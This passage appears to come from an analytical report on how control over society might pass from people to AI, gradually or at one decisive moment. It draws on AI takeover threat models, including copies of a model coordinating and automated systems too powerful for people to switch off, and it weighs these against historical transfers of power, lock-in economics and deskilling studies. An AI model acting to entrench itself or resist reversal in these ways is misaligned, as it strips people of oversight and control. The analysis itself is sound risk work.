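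The AI Futures Project presents this plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. If the race continues and the companies manage to make their systems obey, it expects a tiny group, perhaps a single person, to control the world's only superintelligences for some months. Those systems would present the group with options, some of which would amount to taking over the world. This choice would also happen at a distinct moment, but the public might not know about it, and the group would have to rely on the systems to explain what the options meant. A moment when the public could say no won't necessarily come about by itself, so institutions would have to create one.

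### Many small decisions

Another reader of the AI Futures Project's draft doubted that anyone would ever make a decision that clearly felt like handing over trust. The reader compared AI systems to employees. A company's staff could destroy it if they all decided to, and a country's workers could expropriate its shareholders if they all acted together. Yet it would be odd to say that the shareholders had handed over trust to the workers, and even odder to give a date for it. The reader preferred to ask how much oversight people have, how good the checks and balances are, and whether power lies with one AI system or with many competing ones. The draft's author liked the comparison and was less satisfied with the proposed terms because of it.

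The comparison works less well for copies of a single model. Millions of workers have different interests and find it hard to act together, which protects shareholders. Many thousands of copies of Agent-4 might coordinate far more easily. The number of independent systems a society uses therefore matters, but it too changes gradually, with each purchase by a firm or ministry.

Hendrycks and colleagues treat the intelligence recursion as a sharp step, but they also describe a gradual loss of control. AI systems start by writing emails and doing administrative work. Later they run complex projects, then whole departments, then supply chains too large for any human to manage. Competition drives the process, as it does in Kulveit and colleagues' account, and people who try to oversee the systems find that business now moves too fast to follow. In the end people have lost the skills to take over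 again, and they can't switch the systems off without losing their livelihoods. Each decision along the way seems sensible because it saves time or money. The economist Alfred Kahn called this pattern the tyranny of small decisions.

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave two reasons why people couldn't reverse such a process. He imagined them delegating their work to something like 100 billion AI "employees". People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the system as a whole would be powerful enough to stop them. Almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting AI systems as people, would oppose rolling back the changes. Christiano said it would be too late once those employees existed. But a society would create them over time, and he didn't say how many it could create before it was too late.

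His earlier account in *What failure looks like* also includes a sudden break. He expected an unrecoverable catastrophe to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because society would then first be too weak to recover from many automated systems failing at once. If people had handled every small failure well until then, they might never have had a medium-sized one as a warning. If the catastrophe came during a war, historians could date the loss to that war, although the same war might have done no lasting damage some years earlier, when fewer institutions depended on automation.

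Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a "decisive" hypothesis from an "accumulative" one. On the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control, ends humanity or its prospects. Kasirzadeh cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who counts only a single decisive event as an existential catastrophe, not a series of events that add up to a bad result. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions caused by AI build up and interact until society has lost its resilience, and then a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

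Her main scenario takes place in 2040. Fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, AI-driven networks of hijacked devices attack power grids, and surveillance has spread through both democracies and autocracies. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A society might manage any one of these problems, but in this scenario they occur together and make each other worse.

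The accumulative hypothesis still includes a triggering event, but this could be a modest disturbance that a healthier society would have absorbed, and it need not be anyone's decision. Kasirzadeh compares the process to a glass that shatters under increasing pressure, and she leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. Her scenario ends in collapse. A gradual handover could instead leave a rich and orderly society in which people no longer decide much, and that kind of handover might not need a trigger.

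### Whether people would resist

Jedlička objects that hardly anyone resists in the gradual scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, and he cites past and present resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to sabotage models by poisoning their training data, and unions in the creative industries have gone on strike over the use of AI. The people whose jobs AI threatens are now often highly skilled, which may make them better at organizing. Jedlička imagines politics dividing into "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the AI industry, and radicals who have lost their work or their autonomy to AI.

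He uses the term "social singularity" for the break that could follow, a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect superhuman AI, perhaps before any exists. Voters, strikers or rioters who believe that machines are about to take over could stop or redirect the technology, which would make their prediction false. On this view, the change is more likely to come through a sharp public confrontation, with a date people would remember, than through a quiet, gradual handover.

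Jedlička's examples are good evidence that people resist new machines, but weaker evidence that resistance decides the outcome. He grants that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that suppressing an uprising may strengthen the existing order for decades. Mechanization continued after workers broke looms and threshing machines. Strikes would also lose their force once employers no longer needed the strikers.

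The timing of the confrontation therefore matters a great deal, even though the crowds could look much the same early or late. If people act because they expect superhuman AI, they may do so while employers still need them, and the confrontation could be the last good chance to change course. If they wait until most of the work has gone, they might only find out that the chance had passed years before.

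Signs of early resistance appeared in 2026, though not all of it concerned handover. Castro cites a survey in which 57 percent of Americans opposed the construction of a data center in their community and 77 percent worried that such centers would raise electricity costs. Cheaper electricity might win some of these people over without giving anyone more say over AI. Jedlička expects different courses in different places, because the European Union regulates AI more strictly than the US does and China's Communist Party controls its deployment more tightly. One country could have an open confrontation over handover while another drifts into it gradually.

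### The dispute of autumn 2026

In November 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies argued publicly about handover. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea". The Straits Times also quotes him as saying that even a cure for cancer would be a terrible sales pitch if people had to give up all control over the future to get it. On November 22 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI.

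Three days later Mills, citing people familiar with internal discussions, reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited earlier public remarks by Amodei, who had said that people would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI and that AI systems might one day lead research groups and give orders to humans. In a 2024 essay he had described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps on principles derived from human values. But he had also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

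Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, but Axios stood by its report. Amodei opposes handing governance to AI, even for efficiency or security, but takes a more mixed view of letting AI complete a whole task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He wrote that this would often be desirable and save many lives, but that it might make sense to slow or stop some uses, including AI that develops more powerful AI. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while building the same kind of products.

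Commentators disagreed about the denial. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) found it consistent with Amodei's other public statements. He called the report's framing uncharitable because some decisions will obviously go to AI systems, and his own coding assistant was making some as he wrote. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thought it reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) objected to Amodei's appeal to democratic processes, arguing that such a process would start with whether to build the technology at all, and that nobody had voted on that.

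Mowshowitz's main complaint was about the whole industry. He argued that most AI companies know people don't want a handover but have no better plan. He said he knew of no alternative that wasn't at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI. He quoted an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" and finds it easy to oppose a handover in principle. But in roon's experience, organizations end up giving more of themselves to AI whatever their original goals, because embracing it has been the best predictor of success. Teslo had met the same resignation in an employee of a large AI company, who didn't prefer permanent rule by AI but saw no other option for humanity once superintelligence existed.

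Amodei, Altman and Wang all reject a deliberate decision to hand over control to AI, but their statements do little to rule out losing it gradually. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Wang co-wrote, describes control slipping away through small decisions that nobody intends as a surrender. If that account is right, whether leaders favor a handover makes little difference to whether it happens.

### When tasks add up to governing

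Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is clear enough in his examples. A million AI-driven cars do not govern anyone as long as people decide where the roads go, who may use them and who pays for accidents. The passenger chooses the destination and can tell whether the car has reached it. People also choose the purpose of a cancer drug, and doctors can test whether it works.

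Whoever drafts a national budget has to weigh pensions against schools, and no later test will show whether the weights were correct. Drafting a budget may also look like a task with a beginning and an end, but a ministry that gave it to an AI system would be handing over part of governing as well as the paperwork. The economy in Amodei's essay raises the same difficulty. Even if its principles came from human values, they would have to be interpreted in millions of cases, and AI systems would do the interpreting.

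Handing over several tasks can also be dangerous even if handing over any one of them would be harmless. Suppose that every government policy goes through five stages, in which someone gathers the facts, drafts the options, chooses between them, carries out the choice and reviews the results. Suppose also that AI systems all tend to make the same serious mistake and never notice it. People at any stage have a 50 percent chance of noticing it, independently of the other stages. With people at all five, the chance that somebody notices is 1 − 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 97 percent. The government then gives the stages to AI one at a time.

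| Stages that people still handle | Chance that somebody notices the mistake | Lost in the latest step, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96.9% | – |
| 4 | 93.8% | 3.1 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 6.3 |
| 2 | 75% | 12.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 25 |
| 0 | 0% | 50 |

Every step is the same kind of administrative decision, but the last causes 16 times as much loss as the first, only because the government has already taken the other four. The steps could come in any order in this example, so the one that causes the most loss could be as routine as automating the review of results.

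Ministers might insist on keeping the choice between options and hand over everything else. By these figures they would catch half of the mistakes, but the real share would probably be lower, because AI systems would have drafted the options and gathered the facts. This would be another case of epistemic handoff, even though the ministers had kept their formal powers.

The figures are invented, and real stages would not be independent. But the example shows how AI could come to govern without any official deciding that it should. Each department can truthfully report that it has only automated a task. The task was safe to automate because people in other departments checked the results, but those departments have been automating too.

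### Several moments of unequal weight

If steps can differ this much, a handover could fall somewhere between a single fateful decision and an even slide, with a few moments that matter far more than the rest. Jedlička expects branching points of this sort and gives two examples from railway history. In Britain, a dispute over incompatible track widths ended with the Gauge Act of 1846, and Parliament knew what it was deciding. The United States had more than twenty track widths before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped make one of them the standard, though few people at the time would have counted the outcome of the war as a decision about railways.

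Some decisions in a handover to AI could be as clear-cut as the Gauge Act, such as an order to deploy autonomous weapons or a vote on whether to withdraw a system like Agent-4. They would be easiest to recognize where a law already required somebody to sign.

Other moments would resemble the Civil War in that nobody at the time was thinking about their effect on the handover. A ministry might save money by not replacing its last independent forecasters when they retire. Its officials would assume that other departments still had people checking the figures, and would expect the chance of catching a mistake to fall by about 3 percentage points. If the other departments had made the same assumption, the chance would actually fall by 50 points. With better records of where people still do the checking, the officials would have seen the danger in time.

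No such record could have warned them about future events. Suppose a war broke out two years later, and the government needed its automated forecasts but had nobody to spare to check them. Before the war, the ministry could have hired new forecasters within a year or so, and the retirements would have been a small saving. The war would have made the retirements one of the most important moments in the handover, long after the officials had moved on.

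## Past transfers of political power that had no clear date

Political power has often shifted gradually, though always from some people to others. Historians still disagree about the decisive date, if there was one, in several of the best-studied cases, even though they know how those transfers ended.

### Rome from 27 BC

By 30 BC Octavian, the adopted son of Julius Caesar, had defeated his last rival in the civil wars and controlled Rome's armies. In January 27 BC he announced that he was returning the state to the Senate and people. The Senate gave him the name Augustus and asked him to keep several provinces, including Gaul, Syria and most of Spain, for ten years. Most of the legions were in those provinces. He was also one of the two consuls, the republic's highest annual officials, and won re-election every year until 23 BC.

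In 23 BC Augustus resigned as consul. In exchange he received the powers of a tribune, which let him propose laws and veto the acts of other officials, although he never became a tribune. The Senate also gave him authority over the governors of the remaining provinces. He became chief priest in 12 BC, after the previous one died. The Senate renewed his command five times before he died in AD 14.

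Most of Augustus's powers had precedents. Tribunes had used their veto for centuries, and the general Pompey had governed Spain through deputies while staying near Rome. But no one before Augustus had held all of these powers together and kept them for decades. He wrote in his account of his career that he had no more official power than his colleagues in each office and surpassed them only in influence, a claim that was roughly true of each office taken separately.

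Under Augustus, the Senate still met, the courts sat and citizens elected consuls. The election of officials did not move from the popular assemblies to the Senate until AD 14, under his successor Tiberius. The historian Tacitus, writing about a century later, reports that the people only grumbled. He adds that by AD 14 hardly anyone was left who had seen the republic.

Historians have dated the end of the Roman Republic to 49 BC, when Caesar marched on Italy, to 42 BC, when the last large republican army lost at Philippi, and to 31, 27 or 23 BC, among other years. The conventional start of the empire is 27 BC, when Augustus claimed to be giving power back. Historians mostly agree about the events but differ over what made Rome a republic. Those who think it was open competition for office choose an early date, while those who look at the legal powers of one man choose 27 or 23 BC.

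The Roman Senate's legal powers outlasted its ability to use them. After soldiers of the imperial guard murdered the emperor Caligula in AD 41, senators met to debate restoring the republic. While they talked, the guard proclaimed Caligula's uncle Claudius emperor, and the senators had no army to match it. They still had the right to restore the republic, but the set of means *M* described earlier no longer contained a plan that would work.

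### The Enabling Act of 1933

Germany's Enabling Act appears to be a transfer of power with a clear date. On 23 March 1933 the Reichstag, the national parliament, voted 444 to 94 to let Adolf Hitler's government make laws without it, including laws that departed from the constitution. Only the Social Democrats voted against. The Communist deputies were under arrest or in hiding, and Nazi stormtroopers stood in the hall. The act was due to expire after four years, but a Reichstag without opposition parties extended it in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it by decree in 1943.

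By the time of the vote, the Reichstag had already lost most of its lawmaking to the president. Article 48 of the constitution allowed the president to issue emergency decrees, which the Reichstag could revoke. In July 1930 the Reichstag rejected the budget plans of the chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, and President Paul von Hindenburg put them into force by decree. When the deputies revoked the decree, Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag and then issued a new decree. The number of laws passed by the Reichstag fell from 98 in 1930 to 5 in 1932, while the number of emergency decrees rose from 5 to 66.

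The act, then, mostly confirmed a loss of power that the Reichstag had already suffered. Even the arrests that thinned out the opposition were based on an earlier decree suspending basic civil liberties, which Hindenburg had signed on 28 February after a fire in the parliament building.

The act changed more for Hindenburg. Hitler had needed the president's signature on every emergency decree, and now he could legislate without it. But Hindenburg could still dismiss him, and the act would lapse if a different government took office. This check disappeared only when Hindenburg died in August 1934 and Hitler took over the presidency. Parliament and the president therefore had different points of no return, and neither was exactly the date of the vote on the act.

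The decrees of 1930 did not have to end in dictatorship either. Friedrich Ebert, Germany's president from 1919 to 1925, had used Article 48 well over a hundred times, and the Reichstag passed two short-term enabling acts during the crisis of 1923. When that crisis was over, parliament went back to making laws. Historians who call July 1930 the beginning of the end know what happened in 1933, but a deputy at the time could reasonably have expected parliament to recover as it had after 1923.

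### Backsliding by lawful steps

Gradual weakening from within has become a typical way for a democracy to decline. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo, who gave this process its usual name, defines backsliding in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) as the state-led weakening or removal of the institutions that sustain a democracy. In one form, "executive aggrandizement", elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one by one. Cleary and Öztürk (2022) explain in *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?* that Bermeo distinguishes this from a military coup and from an "executive coup", such as Peruvian president Alberto Fujimori's shutdown of Congress in 1992.

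Bermeo found that open-ended coups and blatant election-day fraud had become rarer since the Cold War, while executive aggrandizement had become more common. She called the newer forms especially vexing because they draw legitimacy from the institutions that supporters of democracy promote. An elected parliament passes the laws that expand the executive's power, and a court may uphold them. But she judged the newer mix easier to reverse than the old one.

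*How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy* (Huq and Ginsburg, 2018) describes the same process from a legal point of view. It separates "authoritarian reversion", a fast and nearly complete collapse, from "constitutional retrogression", in which competitive elections, freedom of speech and association, and the rule of law all decay slowly at the same time. Each measure that contributes to retrogression may be lawful and even defensible alone. For example, Hungary lowered the retirement age of its judges from 70 to 62 in 2011. A retirement age of 62 does not in itself threaten anyone's freedom, but the change let the government replace many senior judges at once.

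A court that reviews one law at a time can miss the harm that several laws do in combination. Opponents who call the first measure an attack on democracy sound alarmist, but if they wait until the pattern is obvious, they may have lost the courts and broadcasters they would need to resist it.

The formal legal change can also come last. El Salvador's constitution barred presidents from immediate re-election. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Congress controlled by President Nayib Bukele's party replaced judges on the Supreme Court, after which Bukele won a second consecutive term in 2024. Congress abolished presidential term limits only in 2025.

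Some steps in these cases were unlawful. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) notes that after 2015 Poland's ruling party, Law and Justice, refused to recognize judges the previous government had appointed to the Constitutional Tribunal, and put loyalists in their place. Such a breach gives opponents something specific to protest against, which a purely lawful process might not.

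### How often countries recovered

Rome, Weimar Germany and Hungary are famous because things went wrong there, so they are a poor guide to how often a gradual loss becomes permanent. In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) looked for every substantial decline in democracy since 1900 and counted how many were reversed. They used the Electoral Democracy Index, which gives each country a score from 0 to 1 for every year, based largely on expert ratings. The index is produced by V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg.

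A decline begins in a year when the score falls by at least 0.01, and it counts only if the total loss reaches 0.10. It ends when the score rises by 0.03 in a year or by 0.10 over five years, or when it stays flat for five years. If a recovery of at least 0.10 begins within five years after the decline's last year, the two together are now called a U-turn.

The five-year limit is arbitrary, as Nord and colleagues acknowledge, and it affects how some cases are classified. Argentina had two military dictatorships that each lasted about seven years, beginning in 1966 and 1976. The recovery from the first counts as a U-turn because it began five years after the decline ended, while the recovery from the second does not count because it began after six.

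The 2025 version found 102 U-turns between 1900 and 2023, or 52 percent of all declines. For the last 30 years, the share was 73 percent. These percentages depend on how ongoing declines end. In the 2024 version, 48 percent of finished declines were U-turns, but counting the 40 unfinished declines as failures to recover would have lowered the share to 40 percent.

In 90 percent of the U-turns, the country regained or exceeded its earlier level of democracy. Since 52 percent of declines became U-turns, a little under half of all declines ended in a full recovery.

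"Full" recovery is also a generous term, because it includes any country whose final score is less than 0.10 below its original one. A country could fall from 0.70 to 0.40, climb back to 0.61 and count as fully recovered. If it did the same thing twice more, losing 0.09 overall each time, it would have made three full recoveries and ended at 0.43. Bianchi and colleagues no longer call a country a democracy when its score is below 0.5.

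In the 2024 version, democracy declined faster than it recovered. The average U-turn had a decline of 2.9 years, 2.4 years at a low score, and a recovery of 3.7 years. Nearly all the countries spent some time as autocracies in between, including 39 of the 44 that had started as democracies. Most of those 39 became democracies again, so the breakdown of democracy was not the point of no return for them.

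Nord and Lindberg (2025), in *U-turns – The Hope for Democratic Resilience*, report that no democracy that broke down had regained its previous level after a decline of more than ten years, with the possible exception of Bolivia. They conclude that reversal becomes close to impossible after a decade. This pattern doesn't prove that the passage of time itself prevented recovery. Declines may last longest in countries where the opposition was weak from the beginning, and where recovery would have been unlikely in any year.

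Hungary has since become a test of the ten-year pattern. In spring 2026 Viktor Orbán lost power after sixteen years, and Péter Magyar's party won 71 percent of the seats in parliament, enough to amend the constitution. Scheppele (2026) warns in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* that people who can block reforms remain in office and that no new leader has a replacement government or judiciary ready. Carothers (2026) writes in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* that by September the government was making energetic progress despite some stumbles. Orbán's defeat shows that voters could still remove him, but it will take years to find out whether they can also get back the institutions they had in 2010.

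Many recoveries don't last. Bianchi and colleagues looked at 21 cases since 1994 in which a country had returned to democracy. Five were too recent to judge, and 14 of the other 16 failed to hold their new level of democracy for five years. Only Mali and Malawi held theirs that long, and both had stopped being democracies by the sixth year. The test was strict, however. Bianchi and colleagues counted a drop of more than 0.05 as failure, which is half the loss that Nord and colleagues require to call a change a decline, so some of the failures may have been fairly small setbacks.

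Zambian voters replaced an increasingly authoritarian president in 2021, and the country was a democracy again by 2022. By 2025 it had slipped back into autocracy under the new president, according to *Democracy Report 2026*, although it still met the technical definition of a U-turn, in which a decline in democracy is followed by a recovery.

Dates in these data are always retrospective. A country that loses 0.02 a year takes five years to lose 0.10, and only then does the first of those years count as the start of a decline. In the successful cases that Nord and Lindberg describe, the decline had stopped after four years on average. A slow decline could therefore enter the record after the point when successful opponents had usually stopped theirs. V-Dem also recalculates its scores for all past years annually, so recorded dates can change.

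### Rulers who needed people

Augustus, Hitler and Orbán all depended on people to work, fight and pay taxes, which gave their opponents a way to resist. AI could remove that dependence. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared the politician Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Workers began a general strike, many civil servants ignored his orders, and officials at the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up after four days. If software had run the ministries, the bank and the power stations, the rebels would have needed only to control the software. The recovery rates since 1900 all come from a world where people could refuse in this way, so they probably overstate the chance of recovery after a handover to AI.

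These past transfers also involved a leader whom people could try to remove. In many recent U-turns, opposition parties united behind a candidate and defeated the incumbent at an election. A gradual handover to AI may have no incumbent, and if voters replaced their government, the new ministers would rely on the same AI systems as the old ones. But a reversal could be easier in one respect, because AI systems that don't seek power would not resist being replaced, whereas Orbán campaigned to stay in power and Hitler had his opponents killed.

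## How small steps become hard to undo

An AI system can be very expensive to replace even if it never resists replacement. Most of the expense builds up after people start using it, so they give that expense little weight when deciding whether to adopt the system. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. A society can easily change a technology early on, but it knows too little about the harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, change has become slow and costly.

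Collingridge also proposed remedies, which later writers have often neglected (Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). He advised societies to keep several options open, to prefer technologies that still work tolerably after a mistake, and to manage entrenchment. He also favored many small units over a few large ones that depend on specialized infrastructure. A country that took this advice wouldn't run all its hospitals on one AI system, even the best available, so that some hospitals could teach the others to work without it.

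### Loss of human skill

The best evidence on whether routine AI use weakens people's skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large intestine with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced AI for spotting polyps in late 2021. After that, whether an examination used AI depended on its date. They compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction with those done without it in roughly the three months after.

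Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648. The drop was 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and paid less attention without it.

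But the two groups of patients may not have been comparable. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, so the centers took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male. The drop remained after adjusting for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the groups probably differed in other ways too. The study also did not record how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find. The two centers with the highest initial rates had the largest drops, which could happen if those initial rates were partly due to luck.

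Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. After adjustment, this difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become so much less attentive that the AI made up only part of the loss.

In Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss of skill. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, which is a rougher measure than counting those that found an adenoma. The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3 percent of examinations before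 using AI and in 27.2 percent after they stopped. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, but after adjustment there was almost no change. The trial can't rule out a moderate loss, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors allows for a fall to about 23 percent.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) found that at another center, where half of the rooms had AI, detection without AI didn't decline over three years. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points out that the research team included developers of the AI. On this evidence, trained doctors may become somewhat less attentive while they use AI,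 but they probably don't lose the skill itself within a few years.

A handover could last much longer than that, long enough for the trained doctors to retire. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes the erosion of a skill from "never-skilling", in which people don't acquire the skill because AI does the work they would have learned it from. None of the colonoscopy studies tested never-skilling, which would be harder to reverse because nobody would have a lost skill to recover.

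*Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper of the European transplant society, recommends regular "AI-off" practice to counteract skill loss. Practice alone may not be enough. In the Polish study, nearly half of the examinations in the second period took place without AI, and the doctors still found less. A hospital would also have to test how well its doctors perform without AI, and let junior doctors learn the work before giving them the AI.

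### Systems rebuilt around AI speed

A job handed to AI can grow too large for people to take back, even if they keep all their skills. Suppose that 500 officials at a benefits office decide 10,000 applications a day, 20 each. The office gives the work to an AI system that answers within a minute. Employers and banks then set up software to send a new application whenever someone's income changes, and the number rises to 100,000 a day. Even if all 500 officials had stayed, the office would now need 4,500 more to go back.

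When the same thing happens to a whole economy, Hendrycks and colleagues call the result "irreversible entanglement", meaning that society can no longer separate essential infrastructure and markets from AI without risking collapse. They compare this to the power grid, which nobody can switch off without immense harm.

An arrangement can outlast all of its original parts if each new part has to fit the existing ones. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives the example of the standard railway gauge, which the engineer George Stephenson took over from horse-drawn coal carts. No track from that time remains in use, but the gauge survived because new wagons had to fit the existing track and new track had to fit the existing wagons. Similarly, as long as the employers' and banks' software expects an answer within a minute, the benefits office could replace its AI system only with something that also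 answers that quickly.

The office could protect itself by limiting how many applications it accepts a day, or by deciding in advance what it would drop in an emergency. For instance, it might freeze existing payments at their current level and have officials decide only new claims. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* goes further and recommends deliberate inefficiency, in which humans must deliberate on high-impact decisions even where this is slower. That would mean longer waits and higher staff costs in every ordinary year.

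### Penalties for whoever withdraws first

An organization that gives up AI on its own may lose customers to those that keep it. The economist W. Brian Arthur studied a related problem in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He showed that when technologies become more attractive as more people adopt them, chance events can lock an economy into one that isn't the best available, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not get the economy out.

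Puffert reproduces one of Arthur's numerical examples. Technology A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10, and the payoff rises by 1 with every ten adoptions. Technology B starts at 4 but rises by 3 with every ten. Adopters arrive one at a time and choose whichever is better at that moment, so they all choose A. After 60 adoptions, A's payoff is 16, but B's would have been 22 after the same number.

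If the example is applied to delegation, A is handing a function over to AI completely, and B is developing ways of working in which people stay in charge. A government that wants B has to make up the full difference in payoff until B can compete, because a smaller subsidy has no effect. If it starts before anyone has adopted A, it has to support 20 adopters, at a total cost of 63. If it starts after 90 adoptions of A, it has to support 50 adopters, at a total cost of about 383, six times as much.

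The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that people can often foresee such a trap and avoid it. The supplier of B could sell below cost at first and recover the money later. They also argued that if nobody finds it worthwhile to switch, switching may cost more than it would gain. A well-known alternative to the standard typewriter keyboard, for example, seems to be at most 2 to 6 percent more efficient, which may not justify retraining typists. Puffert answers that people usually can't foresee which new technology will turn out better.

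A firm that delegates to AI keeps the profit, while everyone bears the loss of human influence. So even a firm that correctly foresaw the whole handover might have no reason to stop delegating.

Coordination can remove the penalty for going first. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, used the side of the road people drive on as an example of a lock-in that small rewards to individual drivers would not change. Swedes drove on the left, and 83 percent of voters opposed switching in a 1955 referendum. The government later decided to switch anyway, and the whole country moved to the right at 5 a.m. on September 3, 1967. An agreement to stop using AI for some function would be harder to enforce, because a company that secretly kept using it would be harder to spot than a driver on the wrong side of the road.

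### Interests that profit from the new arrangement

Once a technology supports enough jobs and incomes, its beneficiaries have a reason to defend it. Unruh (2000) argued in *Understanding carbon lock-in* that industrial economies became dependent on fossil fuels because technologies and institutions developed together and reinforced each other. The same could happen with AI. A city might come to depend on taxes from a data center, and a pension fund on shares in the company that runs it. Both would oppose a reversal because they would lose a lot of money, even if they had no wish to reduce human influence over society. Most other people would have less reason to push for a reversal, since each would gain only a little influence from it.

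Governments can sometimes reverse a step by compensating the companies that would lose from the reversal. Germany's 2020 law to end coal power promised operators of lignite plants 4.35 billion euros. This gets harder as an industry grows, and a state that took most of its revenue from AI companies could hardly afford to compensate them. A cheaper precaution is to let every contract for an AI system expire unless the legislature renews it. Supporters of the system then have to win a new vote every few years, instead of only having to block a vote to cancel a permanent contract.

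### AI influence over the decision to reverse

A government that considers giving work back to people will ask what it would cost, and by then an AI system may be producing the estimate. If people haven't done the work for ten years, the system will have little recent data on how well they would do it, so its estimate could be far too high or too low. Officials may trust it anyway. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* warns that clinicians can see an AI recommendation as more objective or easier to defend than their own judgment, even when their judgment is better.

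A right to appeal AI decisions might not make delegation to AI easier to undo. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes "legitimacy laundering", in which an institution sets up a formal appeals process, but AI systems review the appeals and almost none succeed. People see that a procedure exists and accept further delegation. The paper gives no real example of this.

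Institutions can rely less on estimates of what a reversal would do by trying one on a small scale. A hospital that switches off its AI system for a weekend learns how long patients wait and which tasks nobody can do without it, though some patients may get worse care. For larger decisions, a government would still need estimates from advisers who don't use the system.

### A threshold without measurements

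The same paper estimates how long an institution takes to reach the reversibility threshold, beyond which it would no longer find it worthwhile to rebuild human skills. In the main simulation, delegation reduces people's capacity to contest AI decisions by up to 8 percent a year, and disuse reduces it by another 9 percent. The institution crosses the threshold after 15 to 20 years. With other rates, it takes 8 to 50 years.

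Subramanyam Sahoo's paper based the rates in its simulation on research into outsourcing, privatization, forgetting and reliance on AI, and didn't measure any government that had delegated its decisions. The equation for human capacity contains no term for training or relearning, so capacity can never rise. The simulation can't show that recovery is infeasible, because the equation assumes it.

Sahoo also uses a historical test, and reports that US federal spending on prevention fell by 39 percent between 2007 and 2024 and never recovered from the financial crisis. This is little evidence about AI, and the figures are hard to believe because the paper equates 150 billion dollars with 86 percent of federal spending in 2007, when the government spent about 2.7 trillion.

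Sahoo leaves open where the threshold lies for society's major systems. Hendrycks and colleagues don't measure irreversible entanglement or give a test for when a market or a power grid has reached it. Both ideas describe something that could happen, but a government can't use them to work out how much time it has.

### An illustrative model

A simple equation shows how slowly rising pressure could cause a sudden loss. It is a standard example from the mathematics of tipping points, and nobody has fitted it to data on AI:

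d*x*/d*t* = *x* − *x*³ − *p*

Here *x* is human influence, which starts at 1, and *p* is the pressure to delegate. Values of *x* near −1 represent a society in which people have little influence left. The term *x* represents feedback, since people can use the influence they have to protect it. The term −*x*³ keeps influence from growing or shrinking without limit.

Influence *x* settles where pressure *p* equals *x* − *x*³. For positive *x*, this expression has a maximum of about 0.385 (2/(3√3)) at *x* ≈ 0.58 (1/√3). So if pressure rises slowly from zero, influence falls gradually from 1 to about 0.58, then collapses once pressure exceeds 0.385.

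| Pressure *p* | Influence as pressure slowly rises | Influence as pressure falls again after the collapse |
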